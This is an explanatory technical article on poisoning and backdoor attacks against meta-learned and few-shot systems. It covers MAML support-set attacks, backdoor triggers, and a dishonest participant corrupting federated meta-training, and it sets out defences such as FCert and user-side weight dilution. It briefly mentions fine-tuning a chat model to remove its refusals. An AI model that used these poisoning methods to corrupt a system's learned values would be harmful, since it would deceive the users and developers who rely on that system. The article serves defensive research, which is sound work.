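# How corrupted starting weights and a few hostile examples can change an AI system's learned values

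## How fast-adapting systems acquire values, and where an attacker can interfere

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", trains a machine learning system on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a handful of examples, whereas ordinary training needs a large dataset for each task. A meta-learned image classifier can recognise a new kind of object after seeing one or a few pictures of it, and a meta-learned robot can work out what its owner wants from a few demonstrations. These systems learn quickly because their earlier training gives them good starting weights, which need little further adjustment. This also makes them attractive to attack. An attacker who corrupts the starting weights affects everything that others later build on them, and one who targets the new examples instead has only a few to corrupt.

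The system is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses gradient descent to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on given examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

### Training a starting point

The best-known method is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Write θ for the starting weights. For each training task there is a support set, the examples from which the network adapts, and a query set, the new examples on which it then faces a test. The inner update is an ordinary gradient step on the support set:

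φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set)

Here L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to each weight, and α the size of the step. One or a few such steps turn θ into φ, the adapted weights for that task. The outer objective then judges θ by how well the adapted weights do:

minimise over θ: the sum, across training tasks, of L(φ; query set)

Because the adapted weights φ depend on the starting weights θ, the outer update calculates how a small change to θ would have changed the error after adaptation. This requires differentiating through the gradient steps that produced φ. The algorithm draws a batch of tasks, adapts a copy of the network to each, tests the copies, uses the results to update θ, and discards the copies. Finn and colleagues write that it "trains the model to be easy to fine-tune", where fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset.

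A network with a single weight w illustrates how much the starting weights affect the result of adaptation. Suppose the loss is (w − t)², where t is the value the support examples point to, and the step size α is 1/4. The gradient is 2(w − t), so one step moves the weight halfway from its starting value θ to t. An attacker who shifts either θ or t by 1 therefore shifts the adapted weight φ by 1/2. After three steps, the same shift in θ moves φ by only 1/8, while the shift in t moves it by 7/8. An attacker who sets the starting weights has more influence when the system adapts in fewer steps.

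*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) generalises this idea. In linear regression, a few gradient steps from θ give exactly the answer a Bayesian reasoner would reach with a bell-curve prior centred on θ. (A prior is the probability a reasoner gives each possibility before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards.) The correspondence is looser in nonlinear networks, where the adapted weights still behave like the peak of a posterior, but an implicit one that nobody has written down.

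The same method can also teach a system what to pursue. A reward function scores outcomes, and a reinforcement-learning system learns to act so that its score is high. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from an expert's demonstrations, but many reward functions can fit a few demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by applying MAML to the reward function. They trained the starting weights θ so that a few gradient steps on some demonstrations of a task would make other demonstrations of that task likely, and they describe the resulting θ as a learned prior over rewards. In their example, a robot moving through a home has a different errand in each task but must always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. On this picture, the starting weights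 hold what stays constant across tasks and the demonstrations supply the errand, so corrupting the weights does different damage from corrupting the demonstrations.

### Adapting without changing the weights

Black-box meta-learning drops the inner gradient step, so any adaptation happens inside the network's computation. A single network takes the support examples and the new input together and produces an answer, and training adjusts θ so that these answers are right across many tasks. *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021) applied this idea to language models. Each training example contained an instruction, a few solved cases and an unsolved one, and the model learned to predict the missing answer. A user can then adapt the model to a new task by changing only the text. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for personal preferences, with each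 user as a task.

Ordinary language models show much the same ability without such a programme. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next word-fragment in a huge body of text, then fine-tune them. Part of the fine-tuning is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Users can adapt the result by fine-tuning it again or by putting examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, named the second method in-context learning. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt would hold, all with its weights fixed. The paper describes in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning and pretraining as the outer loop.

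The pretrain-then-fine-tune pipeline differs from MAML in a way that affects how far attack results carry over. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pipeline a "static" form of meta-learning because results from a later phase never feed back into the weights that an earlier phase produced. MAML, by contrast, corrects θ based on how the model performs after adaptation. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that standard pretraining optimises the model's loss "out of the box". They tested the difference in a toy network with almost no memory, which updated its weights as it read a text. The updates barely helped when the starting weights came from standard training, but when the weights had been trained with the updates taken into account, the network did almost as well as one with full access to the earlier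 text.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) measured the gap between prompting and gradient updates in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. With a passage in the prompt, the model answered 87.7% of questions about it correctly. After one gradient step on the passage, and without the passage in the prompt, it answered 47.3% correctly. Meta-training the model for that single step raised the figure to 58.6%. The best result without the passage in the prompt was 72.0%, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Those matrices started from meta-trained values; starting from untrained values gave 45.1%.

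Some recent work trains language models to prepare them for their own later updates. Tandon and colleagues did so with models of 3 billion parameters, and *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) poses the problem in the same two-level form as MAML. Most chat models, however, are trained in the ordinary way, with no objective that makes them easy to fine-tune well or makes them keep their safety training when someone fine-tunes them. An attack on MAML is therefore evidence of what can go wrong in a system built to adapt, but finding out whether a chat model shares the weakness requires a separate experiment.

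### Wrong answers and wrong objectives

"Learned values" here means whatever a system acquires in training that determines which outcomes or answers it favours. In a robot, this may be an explicit reward function. In a recommender or chat system, it may be a preference model, which scores one answer above another, or a habit of refusing certain requests. The term does not imply inner experience or desire. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals similarly. It treats a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal.

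One experiment by Shah and colleagues separates a failure of skill from a failure of goal. They took an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit. During training, the agent had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round every obstacle and followed the bot into one penalty after another, although it could see the penalties. This earned it a large negative score, which was worse than the score of roughly zero it would have earned by getting stuck.

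Nobody attacked that agent, and its training reward was correct. But someone who controlled the demonstrations could swap the partner deliberately. The case also bears on remedies, because making an agent more capable can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. If the reward model is skewed, a better world model helps the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related point that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, which a merely confused agent is less likely to do.

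Attacks divide the same way. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on accuracy in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. They write adaptation as φ = f_θ(D), where the meta-learner f_θ takes examples D and produces an adapted model φ. This notation covers both MAML and black-box systems. The attacker slightly alters D to make the adapted model's error on new, unaltered inputs as large as possible. In a narrower version, the attacker targets only one class, so that the adapted model fails on cats, for example, but handles the other classes.

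An attack on objectives has the same structure, but instead of maximising the adapted system's error, the attacker maximises its score on the attacker's own reward function, or how often it complies with requests it should refuse. The system may remain as capable as before, so a test of accuracy on ordinary inputs would reveal an attack that maximises error but could easily miss an attack on objectives.

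The standard security vocabulary divides attacks slightly differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability attacks, which disrupt a service for its users, from integrity attacks, which make a system produce what the attacker wants. Integrity attacks include both making the classifier fail on cats and changing the robot's goal. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, which means removing restrictions that the system's owner imposed, such as a chat model's refusals.

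### Three points of entry

An attacker can interfere before the shared starting weights exist, once they exist and are in circulation, or when somebody adapts them.

To interfere with meta-training, an attacker must control some of the tasks or data that shape θ, or control a participant in the training. The second case arises in federated learning, where many parties train one model together by sending weight changes to a central server. To succeed, the corruption must persist even though honest contributions dilute it and later users adapt the model to tasks the attacker does not know in advance. If it does, it passes into every model adapted from the shared weights.

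With released weights, the attacker controls the file itself, whether by publishing a model, altering a copy of someone else's, or tampering with one elsewhere in the supply chain. No honest participants can interfere, and the attacker can set every weight and take time to test the result before release. The attack is difficult because people have to download the model, and they then fine-tune it on data they choose. Some corrupted models depend on that fine-tuning and look clean until it happens. NIST's taxonomy notes that a small number of foundation models, large pretrained models meant for general use, support a wide range of applications, so one corrupted file can affect many applications.

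To corrupt adaptation examples, an attacker needs no access to θ, only influence over part of the support set, the fine-tuning data or the text in the prompt. The effect is smaller in scope, typically limited to one adapted model or one conversation. Apart from what they must control, attackers may also need to know different amounts about the system. Xu, Li and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the trained weights and the adaptation procedure, which is realistic for a model whose weights are public but much less so for one behind a company's interface. Sometimes the attacker is the customer. A person who fine-tunes a chat model to remove its refusals supplies all of the examples and doesn't need to hide them from anyone.

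An attacker can combine these routes. A backdoor, for example, is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker usually needs to influence the training and later place the trigger in the input.

### Two reward functions and a few comparisons

A small calculation can show exactly how corrupting the starting point differs from corrupting the examples. Suppose a travel-booking system has narrowed down what its user wants to two possible reward functions. Function A ranks the cheapest suitable trip highest, while B ranks whichever trip uses a particular airline highest. From earlier training on other customers, the system has a prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B.

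The system learns by showing the user two itineraries, one that scores higher under reward function A and one that scores higher under B, and recording the choice. A user with A picks the A itinerary 80% of the time, and a user with B picks it 20% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the system multiplies its odds by 4 in favour of the function that matches each choice. (In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn rewards into choice probabilities, the 80% rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39.) The user's actual reward function is A. A comparison is honest if it records the user's own choice, and hostile if an attacker inserted it in favour of B.

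| Comparisons received | Odds, A to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 hostile | 9 to 4 | 31% |
| 2 hostile | 9 to 16 | 64% |
| 3 honest | 576 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 honest, 4 hostile | 576 to 256 | 31% |
| 3 honest, 5 hostile | 576 to 1,024 | 64% |

Two hostile comparisons are enough to make B the likelier reward function, even though the prior favoured A nine to one. After three honest comparisons, the attacker needs five hostile ones, because three cancel the honest comparisons and two overcome the prior. Each honest comparison therefore forces the attacker to add only one more, which is poor protection for a system whose main appeal is that it needs very few examples.

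An attacker can also corrupt the prior and leave the comparisons alone. If the attacker swaps the two starting probabilities, so that A starts at 0.1, the user can correct the error with two honest comparisons. If A starts at one in a thousand, it takes five, and at one in a million, ten. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically as A's starting probability shrinks. But if A starts at exactly zero, no number of comparisons is enough, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. The system will keep booking the airline's flights no matter how often the user chooses the cheaper trip.

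Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a similar general result. They treat the mix of pretraining tasks as a prior and study an ideal Bayesian predictor that reads T examples of a new task. Their bound on the predictor's error in identifying the task has a leading term proportional to log(1/p)/T, where p is the prior density at the true task. When p is zero, the error does not go to zero as T grows.

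They also found that priors with heavier tails, which leave more weight on unusual tasks, help a model learn tasks far from its training data but require more training tasks. Such priors can also make a model easier to mislead. If the booking system started with B at 0.4, it would adapt sooner to a customer who is loyal to the airline, but a single hostile comparison would be enough to mislead it about a customer who is not.

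Tampering is easier to detect in this example than in a neural network, because the example's prior consists of two numbers that anyone can read before the first comparison arrives. An auditor who finds a zero next to A knows that something is wrong. A neural network has no written-down prior to inspect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning that training builds an input-output rule that approximates what Bayes' rule would give. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), on synthetic tasks for which the exact Bayesian answer is computable, a trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models) nearly matched that answer after three or four examples. But that comparison was possible only because the researchers had chosen the prior themselves. *Learning Source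 Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss alone does not establish Bayesian behaviour. A network can have a good average loss and still be almost incapable of learning one particular reward function. Without a way to interpret the weights, the practical test is to adapt the network on trial examples and check its outputs, which covers only the cases that somebody thought to try.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison is genuine. If the system instead allowed for a one-in-ten chance that someone had reversed each choice, it would count each comparison at about 2.8 to 1, and two hostile ones would leave A just ahead, at 9 to 8.1. Honest comparisons would lose the same force, so the system would also learn more slowly from its real user. The fixed ratio is also a simplification. In the booking system, no single comparison can count for more than 4 to 1, whoever supplies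 it. A neural network has no guaranteed cap of this sort, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for the examples that change the network most.

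## A few altered images mislead a trained few-shot classifier

In 2020, Xu and colleagues built MetaAttacker, an attack on meta-learned image classifiers that searches for the most damaging changes to the support images. The MAML classifier they attacked had only four convolutional layers, so their exact figures are out of date, but later attacks still use much the same formulation.

Each test task had five classes with five labelled images per class, for a support set of 25 images. MetaAttacker alters a few of these support images but keeps their correct labels, and it doesn't change the new images the classifier has to judge. A conventional adversarial attack alters the image that a finished classifier is about to judge.

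### The attacker's search

Write D for the clean support set, D′ for the attacker's altered copy and φ′ for the weights that the classifier reaches by adapting to D′. The attacker solves this problem:

maximise over D′: the sum, across the clean images in D, of L(φ′; image, correct label)

subject to two limits:

- at most k images in D′ differ from the originals
- no pixel in an altered image changes by more than ε

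The two limits keep the tampering hard to notice. For Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues set ε at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and varied k from one to ten images.

The attacker wants the classifier to have a high error on images it is given later. Those images are not available in advance, so the attacker uses the clean support images as a substitute. If the adapted classifier fails on the clean versions of the images it has just learned from, it will probably fail on other images of the same classes.

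The attacker has to decide which images to alter as well as how to alter them. There are more than three million ways to choose ten images out of 25, so MetaAttacker chooses images one at a time instead of testing every combination. It tries altering each image alone, keeps the one that raises the loss most, then looks for the best image to add to it, and continues until it has chosen k images.

To alter an image, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. In a conventional attack the image passes through a network whose weights stay put. Here the altered image matters only because of the weights it produces, so the calculation has two factors:

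effect of a pixel on the loss = (effect of the adapted weights on the loss) × (effect of the pixel on the adapted weights)

The second factor is difficult because MAML reaches its adapted weights through a series of gradient steps, and the altered image enters at every step. The single-weight network from the previous section shows why the attacker has to follow all of them. Shifting the target t by 1 moved that weight by 7/8 over three steps. Of this, 1/2 came through the last step, 1/4 through the middle one (because the last step halves its effect) and 1/8 through the first. An attacker who looked only at the last step would count only 1/2. In a real network, the contributions can also point in different directions, so this attacker could get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size. Xu and colleagues report that attacks using simpler gradients, which leave out these higher-order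 effects, have little influence on MAML once it takes many steps.

### How much accuracy the classifier loses

The table shows MAML's average accuracy (%) on Mini-ImageNet after one, five or ten adaptation steps. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%.

| Support images altered | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
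| 5 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| 10, with random noise | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| None, random starting weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 |

With one adaptation step, a single altered image lowers the classifier's accuracy by 15 points, and ten push it below chance. Random noise within the same limits lowers accuracy by about one point, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size. Ten altered images leave MAML no better off than a network that starts from random weights, without meta-training (bottom row). These averages cover only tasks on which the unattacked classifier scored above 55%, since Xu and colleagues saw no point in attacking a classifier that had already failed.

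More adaptation steps reduce the damage, whereas in the single-weight network each step increased the pull of the examples. One explanation is that the attacker in that network moved the one target that all the evidence pointed to, while the few-shot classifier still has correct labels and at least 15 clean images out of 25. The classifier measures its error on the images again at every further step, so it has a chance to recover from a bad first step. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment does not test it separately from other possible causes.

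Extra steps are a weak defence against an attacker who controls a large share of the examples. With ten altered images, accuracy falls by 47 points after one step and by 44 after ten. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that MAML otherwise classifies almost perfectly, ten altered images reduce accuracy to 61.4% after one step and 62.4% after ten.

### Spoiling one class through another

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the classifier fail on one chosen class. When they altered all five support images of that class, MAML recognised only about 10% of new images of the class. They then tried altering only the other classes, for instance changing pictures of dogs to make the classifier miss cats. This worked too, most clearly when MAML took a single step. With five or ten steps, altering the chosen class itself was usually more effective. Anyone checking the data by hand may therefore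 find that the images of the failing class are entirely clean.

How far damage spreads between classes depends on how the system adapts. SNAIL, a black-box meta-learner, processes the labelled images and the new image as one sequence, so every labelled image can affect every answer. On Omniglot, it was easy to attack by altering images of either the targeted class or another class. Prototypical Networks turn each image into a list of numbers, average the lists for each class, and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Altering a class's own images also did them great harm, but altering another class's images did hardly any. An altered dog picture can shift the dog average towards the cats but can't move the cat average, and shifting the dog average was evidently not enough to cause many errors on cats.

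### When the attacker does not have the exact model

All of these results assume that the attacker has the victim's exact weights. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) tests how much the results depend on that assumption. Its attack, adversarial support poisoning, also optimises the altered images as a group through the adaptation process. Here, though, the attacker optimises them against some extra labelled images, and the researchers measure the damage on other images.

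For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, which they call a swap attack. The attacker makes ordinary adversarial images, each of which fools a classifier that has already adapted, and puts them in the support set. The method does not account for how the classifier learns, so they expected it to be much weaker.

Against a known model, the jointly crafted sets did more damage than the swap attack. The main target, Simple CNAPs, uses the support set to adjust an image network and then classifies by distance to class averages. With a fifth of each class's support images altered, the joint attack cut its accuracy on aircraft photographs from 78.5% to 7.2%, while the swap attack cut it to 65.3%. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% under the joint attack and to 42.8% under the swap attack. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell less under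 the joint attack, from 90.3% to 68.9%.

The joint attack lost its advantage over the swap attack when Oldewage and colleagues crafted the images on one model and used them on another. The second model was also a Simple CNAPs, and its image network was trained on the same data under similar conditions but lacked the adjustable parts. With half of the support set altered, the joint attack cut the first model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 54.5% to 3.6%. It cut the second model's accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%, and the swap attack did about as well, at 29.9%. On ImageNet, with smaller changes to the images, the swap attack did better, cutting the second model's accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while the joint attack cut it only to 41.8%.

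Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that the two models may draw the boundaries between classes in different places. To test this, they relabelled the support images with the second model's predictions and crafted the attack against those labels. The second is overfitting, meaning that the altered images exploit quirks of one model or depend on the particular clean images around them. To address this, they tried swapping clean images in and out while crafting the attack, and also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the first model's adjustable parts. The table gives the second model's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 with half of the support set altered.

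| How the attacker prepared | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Relabelling to match the second model | 43.9 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Varying the clean images | 41.3 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Dropout, layer by layer | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.5 |

Relabelling made both attacks considerably stronger, which supports the mismatch explanation. The measures against overfitting had little effect. The joint attack never beat the swap attack by a statistically significant margin. Starting the joint attack from images already prepared by the swap method also brought no improvement.

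Keeping the weights secret therefore removes the advantage of the more sophisticated attack, but it does not make the classifier safe. The second model still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, and an attacker who could query it for labels was even more effective. The weights are also often not secret, because many few-shot classifiers are now built on a network that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

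### Backdoors from a handful of images

A backdoor gives the attacker more control than an attack that only lowers accuracy, because the attacker chooses which label the triggered images receive. In *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning*, Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki (2023) formulated such an attack for the adaptation stage and found it effective against MAML. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) explained why backdoor methods designed for large datasets work poorly in few-shot learning.

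The usual attack stamps a visible pattern, called a trigger, on a small share of the training images and gives them the wrong label. In a support set of 25, one such image per class makes up a fifth of the data, and a wolf labelled "bowl" is easy to notice. Learning from so few images also forces a trade-off. With few poisoned images, the classifier learns the real classes and ignores the trigger, but with more, it learns the trigger and gets worse at the real classes. Liu and colleagues tried BadNet, a standard method, on a classifier that trains a new final layer on top of a pretrained network. The attack success rate was 36.2%, but about 19% of triggered images would have been assigned to the target class anyway.

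Their own method avoids the trade-off by choosing a trigger that the pretrained network represents very differently from ordinary images. It then makes faint changes to the whole support set, which move the network's representation of the target class closer to the trigger and those of the other classes further away. Every label is correct, and the trigger doesn't appear in any image until the attacker uses it. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack success rate was 89.1% for the classifier with a new final layer, 81.2% for MAML and 60.1% for Prototypical Networks. MAML's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 65.2% to 63.6%, which a user would be unlikely to notice. Even with one image per class, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time.

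A better pretrained network did not stop the attack. With one version of CLIP as the base, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that separates the classes cleanly also makes it easier to find a trigger far from all of them. After ten more passes of training on a new, clean support set, the trigger still worked 77.5% of the time.

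The attack shares the weakness that Oldewage and colleagues found. When Liu and colleagues crafted the images on one pretrained network and the victim used another, the success rate fell to about 20%, which is no better than chance. Crafting them on several networks at once raised the rate to just over 40%. Researchers have since studied other kinds of few-shot learner, and *Context is the Key* (2024) examines backdoors in vision transformers that learn from examples in context.

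Even a backdoor of this kind controls only the label that the classifier assigns. The attacks in these experiments damage classification, but the results do not by themselves show that an attacker can control a system's values, because an image classifier has no reward function or preference among outcomes to replace.

### Filtering the support set and limiting its influence

One way to defend a few-shot classifier is to check its example images for tampering before it adapts to them. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, found that a classifier given some altered images of a class tends to classify the others in the same set correctly. One classifier they tested did so every time, compared with 78% of the time for clean images. Checking whether the network represents a class's images similarly would therefore fail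 to detect the poisoned set.

The agreement is fragile, however, and their detector relies on this. It holds back one of the five images, passes the other four through a filter that removes fine detail, and measures how much the classifier's scores for the held-back image change. The scores change much more when the set is poisoned. The detector did very well when the attacker had altered all five images. At full attack strength, a randomly chosen poisoned set produced a larger change than a randomly chosen clean one between 94% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the classifier, the dataset and the attack. The detector was weaker when the attacker had altered only one image, partly because that image might be the one held back and so escape the filter. A single altered image also does less harm, but it still lowered accuracy by 15 points in the experiments on MAML.

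The attacks in this test were designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) object in *FCert* that an attacker who knows any defence of this type can design around it. They instead built a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. FCert measures the distance between the features of a new image and those of each support image in a class. It discards the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest, and chooses the class with the lowest average.

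Suppose the five distances for the correct class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and FCert discards one from each end. The average of the middle three is 3. An attacker who can alter one image does the most damage by turning the 1 into a very large number, which leaves 3, 4 and 5 in the middle and raises the average to 4. The same change could raise an ordinary average without limit. Suppose also that the distances for the nearest rival class are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Altering one image there can lower the average from 8 to 7 at most. Since 4 is below 7, the answer cannot change, even if the attacker alters one image in each class.

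This caps each example's influence on an image classifier, as in the travel-booking system. Neural networks usually lack such a cap. The guarantee holds only while the attacker controls fewer than half of a class's images. Wang and colleagues also proved that it can't be strengthened without further assumptions, since some attack with one more altered image than it covers can change the answer or produce a tie.

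*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same form. Its method, LeFCert, also compares the new image with the name of each class, and tampering with the support images cannot change how the model represents those names. The table gives each method's certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test images it classifies correctly with a guarantee that no attack of the given size can change the result. The tests used Tiered-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with five classes and ten support images in each.

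| Support images altered, out of 50 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| LeFCert-LD, faint changes only | 96 | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 |

The sudden drop to zero at five altered images occurs because an attacker may put all five in one class, where they make up half the images. A zero means that the method provides no guarantee, although many actual attacks might still fail. The last row shows a variant that assumes the attacker can make only faint changes to each image. It keeps some guarantee beyond five images but takes about an hour on this benchmark, while the basic method takes seconds.

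Lai and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that FCert was the only earlier certified method designed for few-shot classifiers, so there are still few proven defences. FCert and LeFCert also need a pretrained network that stays fixed while the classifier adapts. In MAML, adaptation changes the network itself, so one altered image can shift the features of all the others and the cap no longer applies. Both methods also assume that the pretrained network is trustworthy, so their guarantees would mean little if an attacker had already corrupted its weights.

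## One dishonest participant corrupts shared meta-training

The attacks on support images did not change the classifier's starting weights. In federated meta-learning, an attacker can change those weights by joining the group that trains them. For instance, hospitals that cannot exchange patients' images might still want a shared starting model for reading scans. They can each send weight changes to a central server, then adapt the shared model to their own classes.

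Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during this training would survive. In most of their tests, the model did not unlearn the backdoor quickly. There was some reason to expect that it would, because honest participants keep updating the shared model, users then adapt it to clean data, and a model that learns quickly might also unlearn quickly.

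### Planting the backdoor

The participants trained with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. In each round, the server sends the current starting weights θ to some of the participants. A participant draws several small classification tasks from its own data, adapts a copy of the network to each, and moves θ part of the way towards the average of the copies:

θ ← (1 − ε)θ + ε × (average of the adapted weights φ)

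After many repetitions, the participant sends the server the difference between its new θ and the θ it received. Unlike MAML, Reptile doesn't differentiate through the inner gradient steps, so it needs less compute.

The attacker follows the same procedure but mislabels some images. In the mini-ImageNet experiment, the attacker put a small visual mark on pictures of a type of sailing boat and labelled them as arctic foxes. The attacker also trains on correctly labelled data, so that the model still works normally on other images, and enlarges its update to outweigh the honest participants' updates. The backdoor can only work on a user whose own task includes the target class, here arctic foxes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that accepts an impostor as one of the user's friends.

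The experiment had four participants, including one attacker, and three took part in each round. The honest participants first trained the model to high accuracy, and then the attacker contributed once. Chen and colleagues then adapted the model to tasks with five classes and five clean images per class, and measured how often it assigned marked images of the affected class to the target class. Random guessing would do so 20% of the time.

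After this single update, the attack succeeded on 77% of marked images in Omniglot and 55% in mini-ImageNet, counting only images the attacker had not trained on. Accuracy on unrelated new classes stayed above 98% on Omniglot, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack. On mini-ImageNet it fell from about 60% to 50%, which a careful user might notice. Chen, Babakniya and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, in *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*. The attack succeeded 90% of the time there, with no visible loss of ordinary accuracy, and it worked as well with eight participants as with four.

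### What honest training leaves behind

Honest participants then continued meta-training without the attacker for 50 rounds on Omniglot and 100 on the other two datasets. The table gives the attack success rate (%) before and after those rounds. It also shows the effect of giving honest users correctly labelled, unmarked images of the affected class.

| Dataset | Correct examples available to honest users | Just after the attack | After more honest rounds |
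|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | None | 77 | 50 |
| Omniglot | In meta-training | 83 | 50 |
| Omniglot | In meta-training and adaptation | 75 | 40 |
| Mini-ImageNet | None | 55 | 48 |
| Mini-ImageNet | In meta-training | 50 | 42 |
| Mini-ImageNet | In meta-training and adaptation | 32 | 25 |
| CelebA | None | 90 | 67 |
| CelebA | In meta-training | 84 | 74 |
| CelebA | In meta-training and adaptation | 76 | 60 |

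Correct examples made little difference when they appeared only in meta-training. They weakened the backdoor more when the user also adapted the model to them, especially on mini-ImageNet, where the backdoor's final success rate was 25%, close to chance. On the other datasets, the backdoor still worked at least 40% of the time. Users can't rely on having such examples, because the attacker chooses which class to affect.

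Longer adaptation didn't remove the backdoor either. Chen and colleagues stopped meta-training right after the attack and had each honest user take 500 adaptation steps, ten times the usual number. When users had no correct examples of the affected class, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Omniglot and about 50% on mini-ImageNet. When they had such examples, the success rate fell by roughly 10 percentage points on Omniglot and 20 on mini-ImageNet. On CelebA, the success rate was still 85% with 15 images per class instead of 5.

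### Why adaptation does not clean the weights

Meta-learned starting weights need only small changes to suit a new task, so a few small steps leave most of them almost unchanged, including those that carry the backdoor. But this can't be the whole explanation, since 500 steps did little more than 50.

Clean examples also do little to change the relevant weights. Suppose a network computes its score for "arctic fox" as u × boat + v × mark, where "boat" is 1 if the image shows a boat and 0 otherwise, and "mark" is 1 if it carries the attacker's mark and 0 otherwise. It answers "arctic fox" when the score is above 1. The attacker has set u and v to 2, so a marked boat scores 4. In gradient descent, the change to each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. None of the user's images carries the mark, so v stays at 2 however many steps the user takes. If none of the images shows a boat,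 u doesn't change either. If some show correctly labelled boats, u may fall to 0, but a marked boat still scores 2 and the network still calls it an arctic fox.

A real network does not use separate weights for the mark and the boat, so training on clean images will weaken the backdoor somewhat. This is consistent with the backdoor's gradual decline over the honest rounds, although the experiments do not isolate the cause.

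### A defence that each user runs

Chen and colleagues designed a defence that users can apply on their own when they adapt the model. It starts by diluting the shared weights with random ones:

θ′ = 0.3 θ + 0.7 × random weights

The user then replaces the final layer, which picks a class from the network's features, with a matching network. This compares the features of a new image with those of every image in the support set and gives the most similar images the most influence on the predicted class. The user trains the comparison weights on the support set, first alone and then together with the diluted network. The attacker never modifies these weights, and training them should make the model rely more on features that matter in the user's own images and less on the mark.

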